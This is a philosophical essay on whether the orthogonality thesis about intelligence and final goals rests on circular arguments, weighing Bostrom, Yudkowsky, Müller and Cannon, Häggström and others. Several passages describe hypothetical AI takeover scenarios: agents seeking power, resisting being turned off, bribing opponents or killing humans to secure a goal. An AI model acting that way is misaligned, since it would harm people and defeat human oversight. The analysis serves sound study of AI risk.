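# Is the orthogonality thesis circular? Intelligence, goals and what each side assumes about rationality

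## What the thesis says and what would make an argument for it circular

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*, which describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". "Orthogonal" comes from geometry, where moving along one of two perpendicular axes doesn't change the position on the other.

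The usual example, also Bostrom's, is an artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The 2012 paper adds a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that calculates decimals of pi for ever. None of these machines need be stupid. A paperclip maximiser might do excellent physics and behave pleasantly towards its makers because it has worked out that both lead to more paperclips in the end.

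The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, also excludes goals that contradict themselves, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

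People who argue that AI could be dangerous use the thesis to reject the hope that a clever enough machine would be bound to become good, in which case a mistake in its design would correct itself. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence, a mind far beyond the human level in almost every field, would share the curiosity, humility and concern for others that people associate with intellectual growth. Yudkowsky says that people can build a nice AI, but if they botch the attempt, the AI will not become nice of its own accord.

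Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows where the thesis fits in the longer argument. Power helps with most final goals, so agents with most final goals will tend to seek it. Developers cannot be very confident, before they release a new agent, that they have trained this tendency out. And an agent with superhuman abilities that seeks power could do catastrophic harm. The thesis supports the second step, because it holds that skill at reasoning about means does not guarantee concern for human welfare or a dislike of power. That step also needs the separate claim that it is hard to give an AI a chosen set of values. The thesis alone does not imply catastrophe, though it removes one reason not to expect it.

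### How strong a claim?

The phrase "could in principle" leaves room for at least four claims, each stronger than the one before it:

1. A highly intelligent agent with a strange final goal is logically possible. Its description contains no contradiction.
2. A feasible design for such an agent exists, one that physics and finite computing power allow, whether or not anyone ever finds it.
3. Human engineers could build one.
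4. Human engineers are likely to build one.

Bostrom's official claim is the first. He says in a footnote that almost any pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but that this does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. In the paper's conclusion he goes further, saying that a machine that cares only about the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. That is a claim about engineering, and logical possibility does not support it.

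Yudkowsky defends the second claim, that "there exists at least one possible agent" of the required kind, though not every design will accept every goal. He also describes a stronger form of the thesis. Suppose aliens paid humanity a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could make them at least as well as those paid humans, and would need no blind spot to stop it noticing that paperclips are pointless.

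Confusingly, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses "strong" and "weak" differently. Its strong thesis is that more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. Its weak thesis is that some suitable environment exists for each such pairing. An agent whose environment forces it to change its goal is a counterexample to the strong thesis but not to the weak one.

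*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mainly criticizes the slide from the first claim to the fourth. Its author ran an informal poll on what the thesis implies about intelligence and final goals, and 14 of 16 people chose no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and some people in the first poll may have read "no relationship" as "no logical entailment". Still, many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which turns a claim about what could exist into a claim about what to expect.

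How strong the thesis must be depends on the opponent. One coherent counterexample is enough to refute someone who thinks that intelligence logically guarantees goodness. Someone who thinks that working minds tend to develop towards goodness can accept the counterexample and still ask to see a feasible design. A government deciding how much to worry needs the third and fourth claims, which depend on evidence about engineering and training that arguments about possible minds can't provide.

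### Means, ends and what counts as rational

In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for them to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to take no such steps. This criticism concerns only the means and accepts the end. A second smoker might know the medical facts, not mind dying at sixty, and be very good at finding cheap cigarettes. This smoker is not irrational by the instrumental standard. If they are irrational, it is because they don't care about their own later life, which is irrational only by a substantive standard, one that applies to ends as well as means. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, note that criticism of ends seems to presuppose values or norms independent of what people happen to be motivated to pursue. Rationalists, who think that reason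 by itself can require or rule out some final goals, believe such criticism can be justified.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" in an instrumental sense, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This skill requires more than consistency between beliefs and intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a driver who wants to reach Memphis, wrongly believes that the road 95N leads there, and stays on it. The driver's intentions and beliefs are consistent, which is all that many philosophers mean by instrumental rationality. On Bostrom's definition, however, the mistake about the road counts against the driver's intelligence. The dispute over orthogonality concerns intelligence in Bostrom's sense.

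To show that someone can meet one standard but not the other, Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagines a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. The man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but replies that the man might still plan superbly.

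The same separation appears in the mathematics of decision theory. In Tarsney's model, a utility function *u* assigns a number to every possible outcome *o*, and the agent picks the strategy *s* that maximizes its expected utility, Σ P(*o* | *s*) · *u*(*o*). The function can rank outcomes in any order, including one that puts paperclips at the top. The formula specifies how the agent should choose given *u*, but not which *u* it should have. Tarsney grants that the model makes a substantive assumption about what instrumental rationality is, but points out that it assumes nothing about the content of the agent's final goals.

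### What Hume's name covers

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching ..." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) distinguishes two theories that are now named after him.

According to the Humean theory of motivation, acting always requires some desire, so beliefs alone are never enough to make anyone act. According to the Humean theory of reasons, a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve some desire of theirs, and that desire is the source of the reason. The first theory implies that learning that smoking kills will not by itself make the contented smoker quit. The second implies that a smoker with no desire that quitting would serve has no reason to quit. One can accept the first and reject the second, and say that the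 smoker has an excellent reason to quit but is unmoved by it.

The orthogonality thesis is about what agents could be like, so the theory of motivation bears on it directly. If beliefs alone never motivate anyone, then moral knowledge alone could not make a paperclip maximiser give up its goal. Bostrom welcomes this support but denies that the thesis depends on it. The theory of reasons bears instead on whether the paperclip maximiser is making a mistake. Someone can think the mistake appalling and still agree that the machine could exist. It is doubtful that Hume held either theory, and some scholars read him as a sceptic about every form of practical reason.

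### When an argument is circular

Each camp accuses the other of assuming what it should prove. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that classical decision theory assumes a priori that intelligence and values are separate, when what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs. Yudkowsky objects that some philosophers answered Hume with "thick" definitions of intelligence, which require an agent's ends to be reasonable. To judge these charges, we need to know what makes an argument circular.

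A circular argument can be valid, since a conclusion always follows from itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* therefore calls circularity an epistemic fault: the argument looks like a proof but gives nobody a new reason to believe the conclusion.

The crudest kind of circular argument has a premise that restates the conclusion. The logician Richard Whately gives roughly this example: freedom of speech is good for the State, because it is in the community's interest that everyone should be free to express their opinions. The two halves are the same claim in different words.

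A premise can also differ from the conclusion but be acceptable only to someone who already accepts the conclusion. Suppose everyone agrees that murder is by definition wrong, and someone argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder. A person who thinks executions are justified has no reason to grant that they are murder. Philosophers disagree about how to define this dependence, and *Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (Ritola, 2009) compares two answers. For Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, an argument begs the question if the arguer's belief in the premise depends on their belief in the conclusion, or on their reasons for believing it. John Biro considers the propositions themselves, so that an argument begs the question if no one could justifiably believe the premise without first having grounds for the conclusion. Ritola would keep both accounts.

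In a dispute between two camps, the position of the person addressed matters most, and *Begging the Question* observes that people usually make the charge of circularity with that person's beliefs in mind. The same argument can therefore be fair to one opponent and circular against another. But an argument isn't circular just because an opponent rejects a premise. If it were, every valid argument would beg the question against anyone who denied its conclusion and rejected a premise to stay consistent. An argument begs the question when the opponent has no reason, independent of the conclusion, to accept the premise.

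The last fault is equivocation, a change in a word's meaning during an argument. A textbook example argues that the end of life is death, happiness is the end of life, and so death is happiness. Equivocation is strictly a failure of validity, but it belongs here because it can hide the other two faults. A premise may be secure in one sense of a word when the conclusion needs another. "Intelligence" is an obvious candidate. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, examines the objection that, in arguments about dangerous AI, the word has an instrumental sense in the orthogonality thesis and a broader sense in claims about superintelligence. "Rational" and "possible" could also change meaning in this way.

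These three tests apply to every argument that follows, whichever side offers it.

An argument can hold by definition without being circular. Whether it is circular can depend on how the person making it came to believe the premise. Ritola discusses the argument that Jones is a man who has never married and is therefore a bachelor, which holds by definition. If the person learned the premise from the municipal registers, the argument gives a good reason to believe the conclusion. The argument is circular if the person guessed from Jones's looks that he was a bachelor, inferred that he had never married, and then forgot the guess.

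A definition can make a claim empty. For example, suppose someone claims that anyone with a reason to act would, if fully rational, be motivated to act. If "fully rational" just means "motivated by all one's reasons", the claim is true by definition, but it places no limit on what could be a reason. Similarly, if "intelligence" means a capacity that can serve any goal, nobody can deny that intelligence can serve any goal. It remains open whether a mind could have that capacity to a very high degree without acquiring particular goals along the way. If "intelligence" includes having good ends, intelligent agents are good by definition, but it remains open whether something that doesn't count as intelligent could plan better than everyone who does. To avoid this problem, Yudkowsky insists that the orthogonality thesis should be true in practice, and not because of how someone "sneakily defined"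 the terms. An empty claim causes trouble only when someone uses it to settle one of these open questions, which requires changing the meaning of the key word partway through the argument.

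## The charge that the thesis rests on how "intelligence" is defined

The simplest argument for the orthogonality thesis takes three lines:

1. Intelligence is skill at means-ends reasoning.
2. Means-ends reasoning can serve any end.
3. So intelligence can go with any end.

Bostrom comes close to this argument when he introduces the thesis. He defines intelligence as instrumental, adds that intelligent search for the best plans "can be performed in the service of any goal", and infers that intelligence and motivation are in this sense orthogonal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, makes the inference more explicitly, arguing that if intelligence is the ability to do sophisticated means-end reasoning, then almost any degree of intelligence, "so understood", is compatible with almost any goals.

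Line 1 is a decision about how to use a word, so the conclusion depends on line 2. Line 2 can be read as the modest claim that, for any goal, some plans work better than others and a good reasoner can look for the better ones. A person who despises chess, for example, can still find the best move. Hardly anyone would dispute this, but line 3 is the claim that an agent could have the skill to a very high degree, hold the goal as a final goal, and keep both. To support that, line 2 would have to mean that having or acquiring the skill never pushes an agent towards some goals and away from others, which is nearly the thesis itself.

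By comparison, a good driver can drive to any address, because driving skill doesn't depend on the destination. It doesn't follow that someone could become a superb driver without caring whether they crash. Perhaps everyone who gets through the years of practice comes to care about arriving alive, or perhaps a few people don't. We would have to look at drivers to find out, because the definition of driving skill doesn't settle it.

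The argument therefore has a gap if line 2 is only about plans. Reading line 2 as a claim about agents closes the gap, but it begs the question against anyone who suspects that great intelligence changes goals, because they have no reason to accept line 2 until they accept the conclusion. Anyone who defends line 2 as a claim about plans and then uses it as a claim about agents equivocates on "can serve".

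Probably no careful defender rests the whole case on these three lines. Yudkowsky argues that a mind can work out how many paperclips a policy would produce and can search for a policy that produces many, so an agent could exist that acts on the answers. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis by describing agents that could exist in our universe. Both arguments may fail, but neither derives its conclusion from the definition of "intelligence".

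Bostrom's case is less clear. *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), an earlier post on the same blog, reconstructs his basic argument as follows: if two parameters are orthogonal, one can vary without the other; intelligence and ultimate goals are orthogonal; so any level of intelligence can coexist with any type of final goal. The blogger points out that the first premise only defines "orthogonal", so the argument depends on the second. Bostrom offers no formal argument for the second premise and instead answers objections to it.

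The argument as the blogger reconstructs it is circular in the simplest way, because its second premise and its conclusion make the same claim in different words. But Bostrom can reply that he stated a thesis and defended it against objections, which is normal and doesn't require a premise that restates the thesis. That defence supports the thesis only to the extent that the objections he answers are good tests of it.

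The same post objects to Bostrom's reply to Parfit, that a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays might still plan superbly. The blogger calls this "a dubious definitional game". If the example works, perhaps it is because people with great skill at prediction and planning could not sustain such an attitude. Defining intelligence as that skill does not show that the two can coexist. Bostrom asks his readers to grant that the man is "not necessarily unintelligent", but someone who thinks planning skill would erode the attitude need not grant it. The blogger admits to having no idea whether anyone could create a superintelligent agent with this indifference, and the objection shows that Bostrom gives no argument on this point, but not that his reasoning is circular.

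### Begging the question, or saying nothing

Critics on internet forums have directly charged that the thesis begs the question. One of them accepts, for the sake of argument, the Humean theory of motivation and its sharp distinction between belief and desire, but objects that if Bostrom is tacitly defining intelligence as what produces beliefs and never desires, he has assumed what he set out to prove.

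Bostrom's stated definition of intelligence leaves open whether a mind that gets better at prediction and planning will also come to want different things. An argument would be circular if it relied on a tacit definition that ruled this out, but the stated definition doesn't rule it out.

The critic's example is a more serious problem for the thesis than the accusation. In it, a person with an overpowering desire for a drug receives a medical treatment that makes them far more intelligent. We can't assume the desire would survive the treatment unchanged. The three-line argument doesn't address whether it would, and anyone who answers by pointing to the definition of intelligence does beg the question. The critic also finds it hard to imagine means-ends reasoning without some sort of desire. A defender can agree, because even if planning requires a desire, it may not matter which one.

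A different complaint is that the thesis is true but empty. In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on Yudkowsky's entry, Geraschenko (2016) worries that people defend the thesis in a "true-but-useless" form and then apply it in a "useful-but-implausible" one, perhaps without noticing the switch. His test case is an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Defenders he had spoken to denied that an arbitrarily powerful agent could have such preferences, and said that "goal space", the range of goals the thesis covers, excludes them.

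Geraschenko thinks the thesis is probably false if goal space contains every goal that our current understanding of intelligence doesn't exclude, because a better understanding is likely to exclude more. If goal space contains whatever goals powerful agents can have, the thesis is a tautology. He would rather find out what the space actually contains. He also suggests that an agent that wants to maximise phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, might have to reinterpret its goal on learning that phlogiston doesn't exist. A paperclip maximiser might likewise interpret "paperclip" more loosely as its physics improves.

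Yudkowsky replied in the same thread that he can exclude circular preferences and a paperclip maximiser should still be possible, as should a friendly AI. He conceded that the size of the space of possible minds can't be the whole argument, since it would support circular preferences as well. He values it as a corrective, because the number of possible minds gives a claim about all AIs many chances to be wrong and a claim that at least one AI has some property many chances to be right. Geraschenko was not persuaded by the appeal to size. He compared it to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are infinitely many whole numbers, even though a theorem rules this out for all of them. He saw no reason why there couldn't be theorems showing that enough cognitive power restricts goals.

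The tautology charge is fair against a defender who shrinks the range of goals whenever a counterexample turns up, but not against one who names the goals in advance. "A superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible" could be false, so it isn't a tautology. The phrase "more or less any" in Bostrom's wording is harmless as long as each exception can be explained without mentioning orthogonality, as with a goal too complicated for a small memory. If the only reason for excluding a goal is that intelligent agents turn out not to keep it, the thesis becomes empty. Where Geraschenko's charge succeeds, it shows that the defender's thesis is empty and that the defender has equivocated to hide this. It does not show that an argument for paperclip maximisers in particular begs the question.

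### Is the definition a choice of values?

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, object to the definition itself. They survey definitions of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in all areas, and look for the values behind each. They regard intelligence as a "thick" concept, like "health" or "well-being", that both describes and evaluates, so calling behaviour intelligent partly means approving of it.

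One of the choices they examine is what they call the instrumentality thesis, which holds that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has, and that being more intelligent is entirely different from being better at telling which ends are worthwhile. They think the ability to judge ends could just as well count as a form of intelligence. The definition researchers adopt also affects what they build. The instrumental definition suits machines that pursue their designers' goals and cannot question them, whereas the wider one suits machines that can dissent. Choosing between those futures, they argue, is a question of values, so the purely instrumental definition is not a neutral starting point.

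Bostrom chose his definition because he wants to predict what different kinds of systems would do, and a system can fail every moral standard and still be powerful enough to strongly influence the world. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could answer that an interest in power and prediction is itself a value. Müller, in *Philosophy of AI*, likewise calls AI's usual notion of intelligence "instrumental and normative", because it comes from a tradition in decision theory about how a rational agent should choose.

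All this can be true without making any argument circular. The definition of "weed" is value-laden, since it means a plant that gardeners don't want, but botanists can still discover how fast weeds spread. A conclusion would be in trouble if it depended on which side's definition of "intelligence" we used. We can test for that by letting "intelligence" include good judgement about ends and using "cunning" to mean skill at prediction and planning. The orthogonality thesis is then a thesis about cunning. The new wording doesn't change whether a supremely cunning paperclip maximiser is possible or how dangerous it would be.

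The exercise also helps critics, because nobody finds it obvious that unlimited cunning could coexist with any goal. If the thesis seemed obvious when it was about "intelligence", some of that impression came from the word. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves conflate the definition with the thesis in a footnote, where they treat "the orthogonality thesis" as Bostrom's name for the instrumentality thesis. The instrumentality thesis is about what intelligence is, so one can accept it and still doubt that all the combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, which is the subject of the orthogonality thesis.

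### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, are not trying to refute the orthogonality thesis. They object to what happens when someone combines it with another premise to argue that AI might wipe out humanity. They reconstruct that argument as follows:

1. AI that far exceeds human intelligence is a realistic prospect, and humans would be unable to control it. (They call this the singularity claim.)
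2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (The orthogonality thesis.)
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true if one reads each charitably, but that doing so gives "intelligence" a different meaning in each. In the singularity claim, it means what humans have, only more of it. They quote Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". They call this general intelligence, and they take it to include the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a goal that the agent takes as given. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the premises.

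A defender might say that instrumental intelligence is part of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon reply that the thesis would then hold only for that part. The machine beyond human control would also have the other parts, they argue, and those might interfere with its goals.

The obvious repair is to use "intelligence" in one sense throughout. Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. Humans have it, and they reflect on their goals, sometimes for ethical reasons. They sometimes change those goals and act on the change. Müller and Cannon think that a person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that there are better things to do. A defender of orthogonality would have to hold that a superintelligence couldn't reflect on its goals, wouldn't reflect on them, would never revise them, or wouldn't act on the revision. Müller and Cannon think that human behavior is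 evidence against all of these, and that orthogonality would therefore need substantial new arguments.

Both premises could instead be about instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon grant that a machine could have this to a superhuman degree, but doubt that this alone would make it a threat to humanity's existence. Programs already play chess and Go better than any human, but a chess program has no information about anything beyond its board, not even what the pieces look like. To become an existential risk, it would have to resemble a chess computer imagined by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which is told to maximise its performance and works out that electricity, computing power and its own survival would all help. It might go on to study its opponents' psychology and conclude that killing all humans is the safest course.

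Omohundro's chess machine considers more than the board. Müller and Cannon describe this as moving to a wider frame, where a frame is the set of things an agent treats as relevant to its problem. In their example, a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and the soldier's problem stays much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the situation changes, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A machine that could threaten humanity would need the general's kind of intelligence, but it is unclear why a machine that can widen its frame so far would not also ask whether its own goal is any good.

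Müller and Cannon develop this argument with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which they call AlphaGo+++. According to people who warn of existential risk, this machine can realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that dominating the world or killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon then list ten thoughts that would apparently have to be inaccessible to it, including that an honest win is more honourable than a bribed one, that it is responsible for its actions, that world domination may involve suffering and the violation of rights, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it if all else is equal, and that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think the line between the two lists looks arbitrary.

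Müller and Cannon consider two further replies that a defender of the thesis could make. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so even the most general intelligence would have nothing to find out by reflecting. This would rescue the thesis, but the defender would have to state the assumption and justify it, and Müller and Cannon say that people who make the risk argument have done neither. The second is that the machine would see what is right but not be moved to do it. They think this also needs support, and that anyone who assumes it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. That last claim is odd, because a machine that understands ethics perfectly and goes on making paperclips is exactly the sort of agent that defenders of the thesis have in mind.

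Müller and Cannon conclude that there is so far no sound argument from superintelligence to existential risk. They acknowledge that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could still do very great damage, and that they may have made a mistake.

Müller and Cannon charge the argument with equivocation, not circularity. They object that its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, whereas a circular argument's conclusion does. They also accept the orthogonality thesis in its instrumental sense, which they could hardly do if their objection were that its defenders had assumed it without justification. If they are right, the thesis stands but loses its most important use.

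### Is all intelligence instrumental?

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He argues that both premises require only instrumental intelligence.

Häggström begins with the four things a defender might say about a superintelligence and its goals. A superintelligence could certainly reflect on its goals, because a machine that couldn't would lack a human ability and so wouldn't be superintelligent. It would also act on whatever goals it ended up with, because AI researchers define a system's goal as what it acts to achieve. How often it would reflect on its final goals is an open question, and the answer may depend on the design. He thinks it would rarely or never revise them outside special situations, because it would judge any proposed change by the goals it already had.

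Häggström then argues that all the reasoning in such a machine serves its goal, including the wide-ranging reasoning that Müller and Cannon take as a sign of more than instrumental intelligence. He says he would be "hard-pressed" to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He proposes to treat all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample.

Häggström distinguishes two senses of "accessible" in reply to Müller and Cannon's list of inaccessible thoughts, which look like counterexamples. A proposition is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. Every thought on the list is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, since humans can consider them all. But more intelligence can make a proposition less strongly accessible. Häggström's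 example is the proposition that the moon is made of green cheese, since intelligent agents are good at not believing false things. If the Go machine never concludes that killing all humans has negative utility, the reason may be that the statement is false as the machine understands the words. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so killing everyone has zero utility if it leaves the number of wins unchanged.

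Häggström suggests that people change their goals so readily partly because they have no clear view of what they finally want, whereas the machine's goals are rigid because it does have a clear view. The nearest human approximation he can think of is a heroin addict who robs his old mother to pay for the next dose. Häggström uses the addict to show how steadfast a goal can be. The forum critic, who uses almost the same example for the opposite purpose, doubts that the craving would survive a large increase in intelligence. Häggström's example can't settle that question, because his addict is not superintelligent.

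Häggström's reply works well against one half of the dilemma, the claim that instrumental intelligence would be too narrow to threaten humanity's existence. A machine's goal of winning at Go gives it a reason to consider things beyond the board, such as electricity, because it can't play without power. It can also learn what promises, rights and suffering are, since these help to explain how humans will behave. There is therefore a principled distinction, where Müller and Cannon saw an arbitrary one, between knowing about something and caring about it for its own sake. This distinction doesn't require the machine to be incapable of any particular thought.

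Müller and Cannon's own example supports him here. Their general gives up a battle to win the war, so she is revising her means to an end she never questions. To illustrate the ability they need, she would have to wonder whether her side ought to win. They also seem wrong to class the thought that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones as "inaccessible". A purely instrumental reasoner has good reason to notice this, because an agent whose goals conflict will waste effort undoing its own work.

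The singularity claim may not need their notion of general intelligence either. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance and leaves open how the machine achieves it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues read him as denying that superintelligence requires generality. A machine could outperform every human philosopher at writing about ethics, and so count as superintelligent in that domain, without acting on what it writes.

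Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, and is consistent with a superintelligence giving the best answers in the world to moral questions. Müller and Cannon misread the thesis as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. In Dung's version, a superintelligence can reconsider its goal but may have no motive to change it. He agrees with Müller and Cannon that the thesis presupposes an instrumental understanding of intelligence. But his reply also depends on the claim that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to goals the machine already has. Opponents can dispute that claim, and those who reject it won't be persuaded by the reply. However, the claim isn't part of the definition of intelligence, so the reply doesn't simply repeat the definition.

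Häggström's reply is weaker against the other half of the dilemma, that an intelligence wide enough to pose such a threat would also see that its own goal isn't worth pursuing. "All intelligence is instrumental" could mean that every mental ability can serve some goal. That is plausible, and Müller and Cannon could agree with it. Skill at moral reasoning helps a machine predict people, but it might also change what the machine wants, just as someone who learns French to get a promotion may end up loving French novels. Or it could mean that mental abilities do nothing except serve the goals an agent already has. This would answer Müller and Cannon, but it is the claim they deny. Häggström has shown at most that every ability can be useful, and the stronger claim doesn't follow from that.

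The green-cheese argument has a similar limit. It works if "better" and "negative utility" mean better or worse for the machine's own goal, but Müller and Cannon plainly didn't intend that. Häggström also considers readings that don't mention the machine's goal, such as a decrease in the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. He says the machine could accept that killing everyone would have this effect and ask why it should care. This leaves the possibility that some things are simply better than others, in a sense any clear-sighted agent would find compelling. Against someone who believes this, defining "better" by the machine's goal begs the question. Häggström raises this objection himself, asking whether he has made "an unjustified assumption of subjectivism". He grants that the right kind of objective morality would defeat much of his reasoning, and that one of his replies would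 then be slightly circular.

Müller and Cannon therefore show that the risk argument could equivocate on "intelligence", but not that it has to. A defender can avoid the equivocation by using the word to mean instrumental skill in both premises, as long as that skill can apply to the whole world. The defender then needs an argument that such a broad skill would leave final goals unchanged, and Müller and Cannon are right that calling the skill "instrumental" doesn't provide one.

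Their evidence on this point comes from humans, who do revise their goals. Dung has two answers. If our final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, then humans don't revise them either. And if humans do revise their final goals, machines may still differ, because their goals may come from a process unrelated to their reasoning. The first answer makes human goals look stable by limiting "final" to drives such as breathing and eating. That fits badly with people who starve themselves for a cause, and it invites the charge Geraschenko made about goal space, since a defender could reclassify any goal that changed as one that was never final. The second answer is better because it is a testable claim about how particular systems work. Dung also says that an opponent would have to show that an agent can't have or learn certain problem-solving abilities unless it has particular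 final goals.

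## Bostrom's claim that no theory of motivation is presupposed

Problem-solving ability might bring particular final goals with it by way of belief. A better reasoner ends up with more true beliefs. Suppose that some of these are moral beliefs, and that nobody can hold a moral belief without wanting to act on it. A good enough reasoner will then want to do what is right. John Danaher, who writes the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, calls this the motivating-belief objection in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*. In outline:

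1. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs.
2. Accurate moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them.
3. Accurate moral beliefs forbid some final goals.
4. So the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to have those goals.

Step 3 would fail if the moral truth were that anything goes, but Danaher thinks this is unlikely. Hume's theory of motivation contradicts step 2 and so supports the orthogonality thesis.

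Bostrom doesn't want the orthogonality thesis to depend on Hume's theory of motivation. Many rationalists reject that theory, so an argument that rested on it would give them no reason to accept the thesis. Bostrom therefore offers four ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. Each replaces Hume's theory with a different premise, and we need to ask whether a rationalist could accept that premise without already accepting orthogonality.

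### Desires strong enough to win

Even if moral beliefs motivate an agent, it may also have a stronger desire. Bostrom says that an agent, "be it ever so intelligent", could pursue any course of action if it had standing desires of "sufficient, overriding strength". A paperclip maximiser might be motivated by its moral beliefs and still make paperclips, much as a smoker who believes they ought to quit lights another cigarette.

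A rationalist can easily accept this about human beings, who often do what they believe to be wrong. Whether it could also be true of a superintelligence depends on why people give in. If the craving wins because it clouds the smoker's thinking, a clearer thinker might resist it. Danaher doubts the premise for another reason. He thinks a moral belief gives a decisive reason to act, so he expects it to motivate very strongly. In a later post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*, he adds that a staunch moral realist would expect moral beliefs to be the overwhelming ones. But a reason can be decisive without motivating strongly, since the smoker may have a conclusive reason to quit and hardly feel it.

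Other critics ask why an overriding desire should survive a large gain in intelligence. The forum critic used the example of a drug user who receives an intelligence-boosting treatment against this part of Bostrom's case. In *Superintelligence 9*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one member raised a similar case, a man with a severe intellectual disability who wants little more than food, sleep, sexual pleasure and the absence of pain, but also has a faint wish to be more capable. The member asked whether the man would still want only those things if magic made him a genius. Another member answered that the man's other goals had been there all along but he had been too limited to notice them, and then restricted the claim to AIs that are smart enough to improve themselves without changing their goals. With that restriction, the claim is true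 by definition and can't reassure anyone who doubts that such AIs are possible.

Bostrom can avoid the question of whether the desire would survive, because a machine could start out with both its intelligence and its overriding desire. His point about overriding desires is also a fair answer to the motivating-belief objection, because it shows how an agent could have moral motives and still act against them. But it isn't an independent argument for the thesis, because he starts from an agent that "happens to have" the desire, however intelligent it is, and the doubter questions whether such an agent is possible.

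Even a rationalist who accepts the premise can deny that an agent that knew the moral truth could care about nothing but paperclips. The agent would have a weak moral motive, which is a second final goal. If it had to choose between two factory sites that would yield exactly the same number of paperclips, and there was a village on one of them, it would build on the empty site. An agent that put paperclips first in every conflict would still be possible. A rationalist who rejects the premise will say that an agent can have a forbidden goal only if it doesn't know that morality forbids it.

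### Intelligence without the motivating beliefs

Bostrom also suggests that an agent could be arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate on their own. If so, step 1 of the objection is false. Danaher at first found the suggestion puzzling, since skill at means-ends reasoning seems to include skill at forming accurate beliefs.

Danaher took it more seriously in his later post, which *Superintelligence 9* quotes at length. An agent is intelligent in Bostrom's sense if it is good at getting what it wants, and it might not need true beliefs for that. Danaher compares this to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that because natural selection favours whatever helps genes survive, it doesn't guarantee minds that form true beliefs. Danaher notes that many people dispute Plantinga's argument, and that the humans who build AIs would presumably want them to form true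 beliefs. But Bostrom needs only the weaker claim that high intelligence doesn't guarantee true beliefs on every subject.

That weaker claim is plausible for many subjects. A brilliant navigator may have no opinions about poetry. A rationalist could accept it for morality too, if moral truths are hard to discover and of little use in planning. But some rationalists think that anyone who reasons carefully can work out moral truths, as with arithmetic. They have no reason to grant that a mind could reason superbly about everything else and never work them out.

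The suggestion that an agent might lack moral beliefs also becomes harder to maintain as the agent becomes more capable. Dung defends the thesis by allowing that a superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions. Such an agent presumably has moral beliefs, so a defender who accepts Dung's description needs a different reply to the objection. If no superintelligence could lack moral beliefs, this part of Bostrom's case answers the objection only for narrower minds, such as a superb engineer that has never considered ethics.

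### A mind with nothing like beliefs or desires

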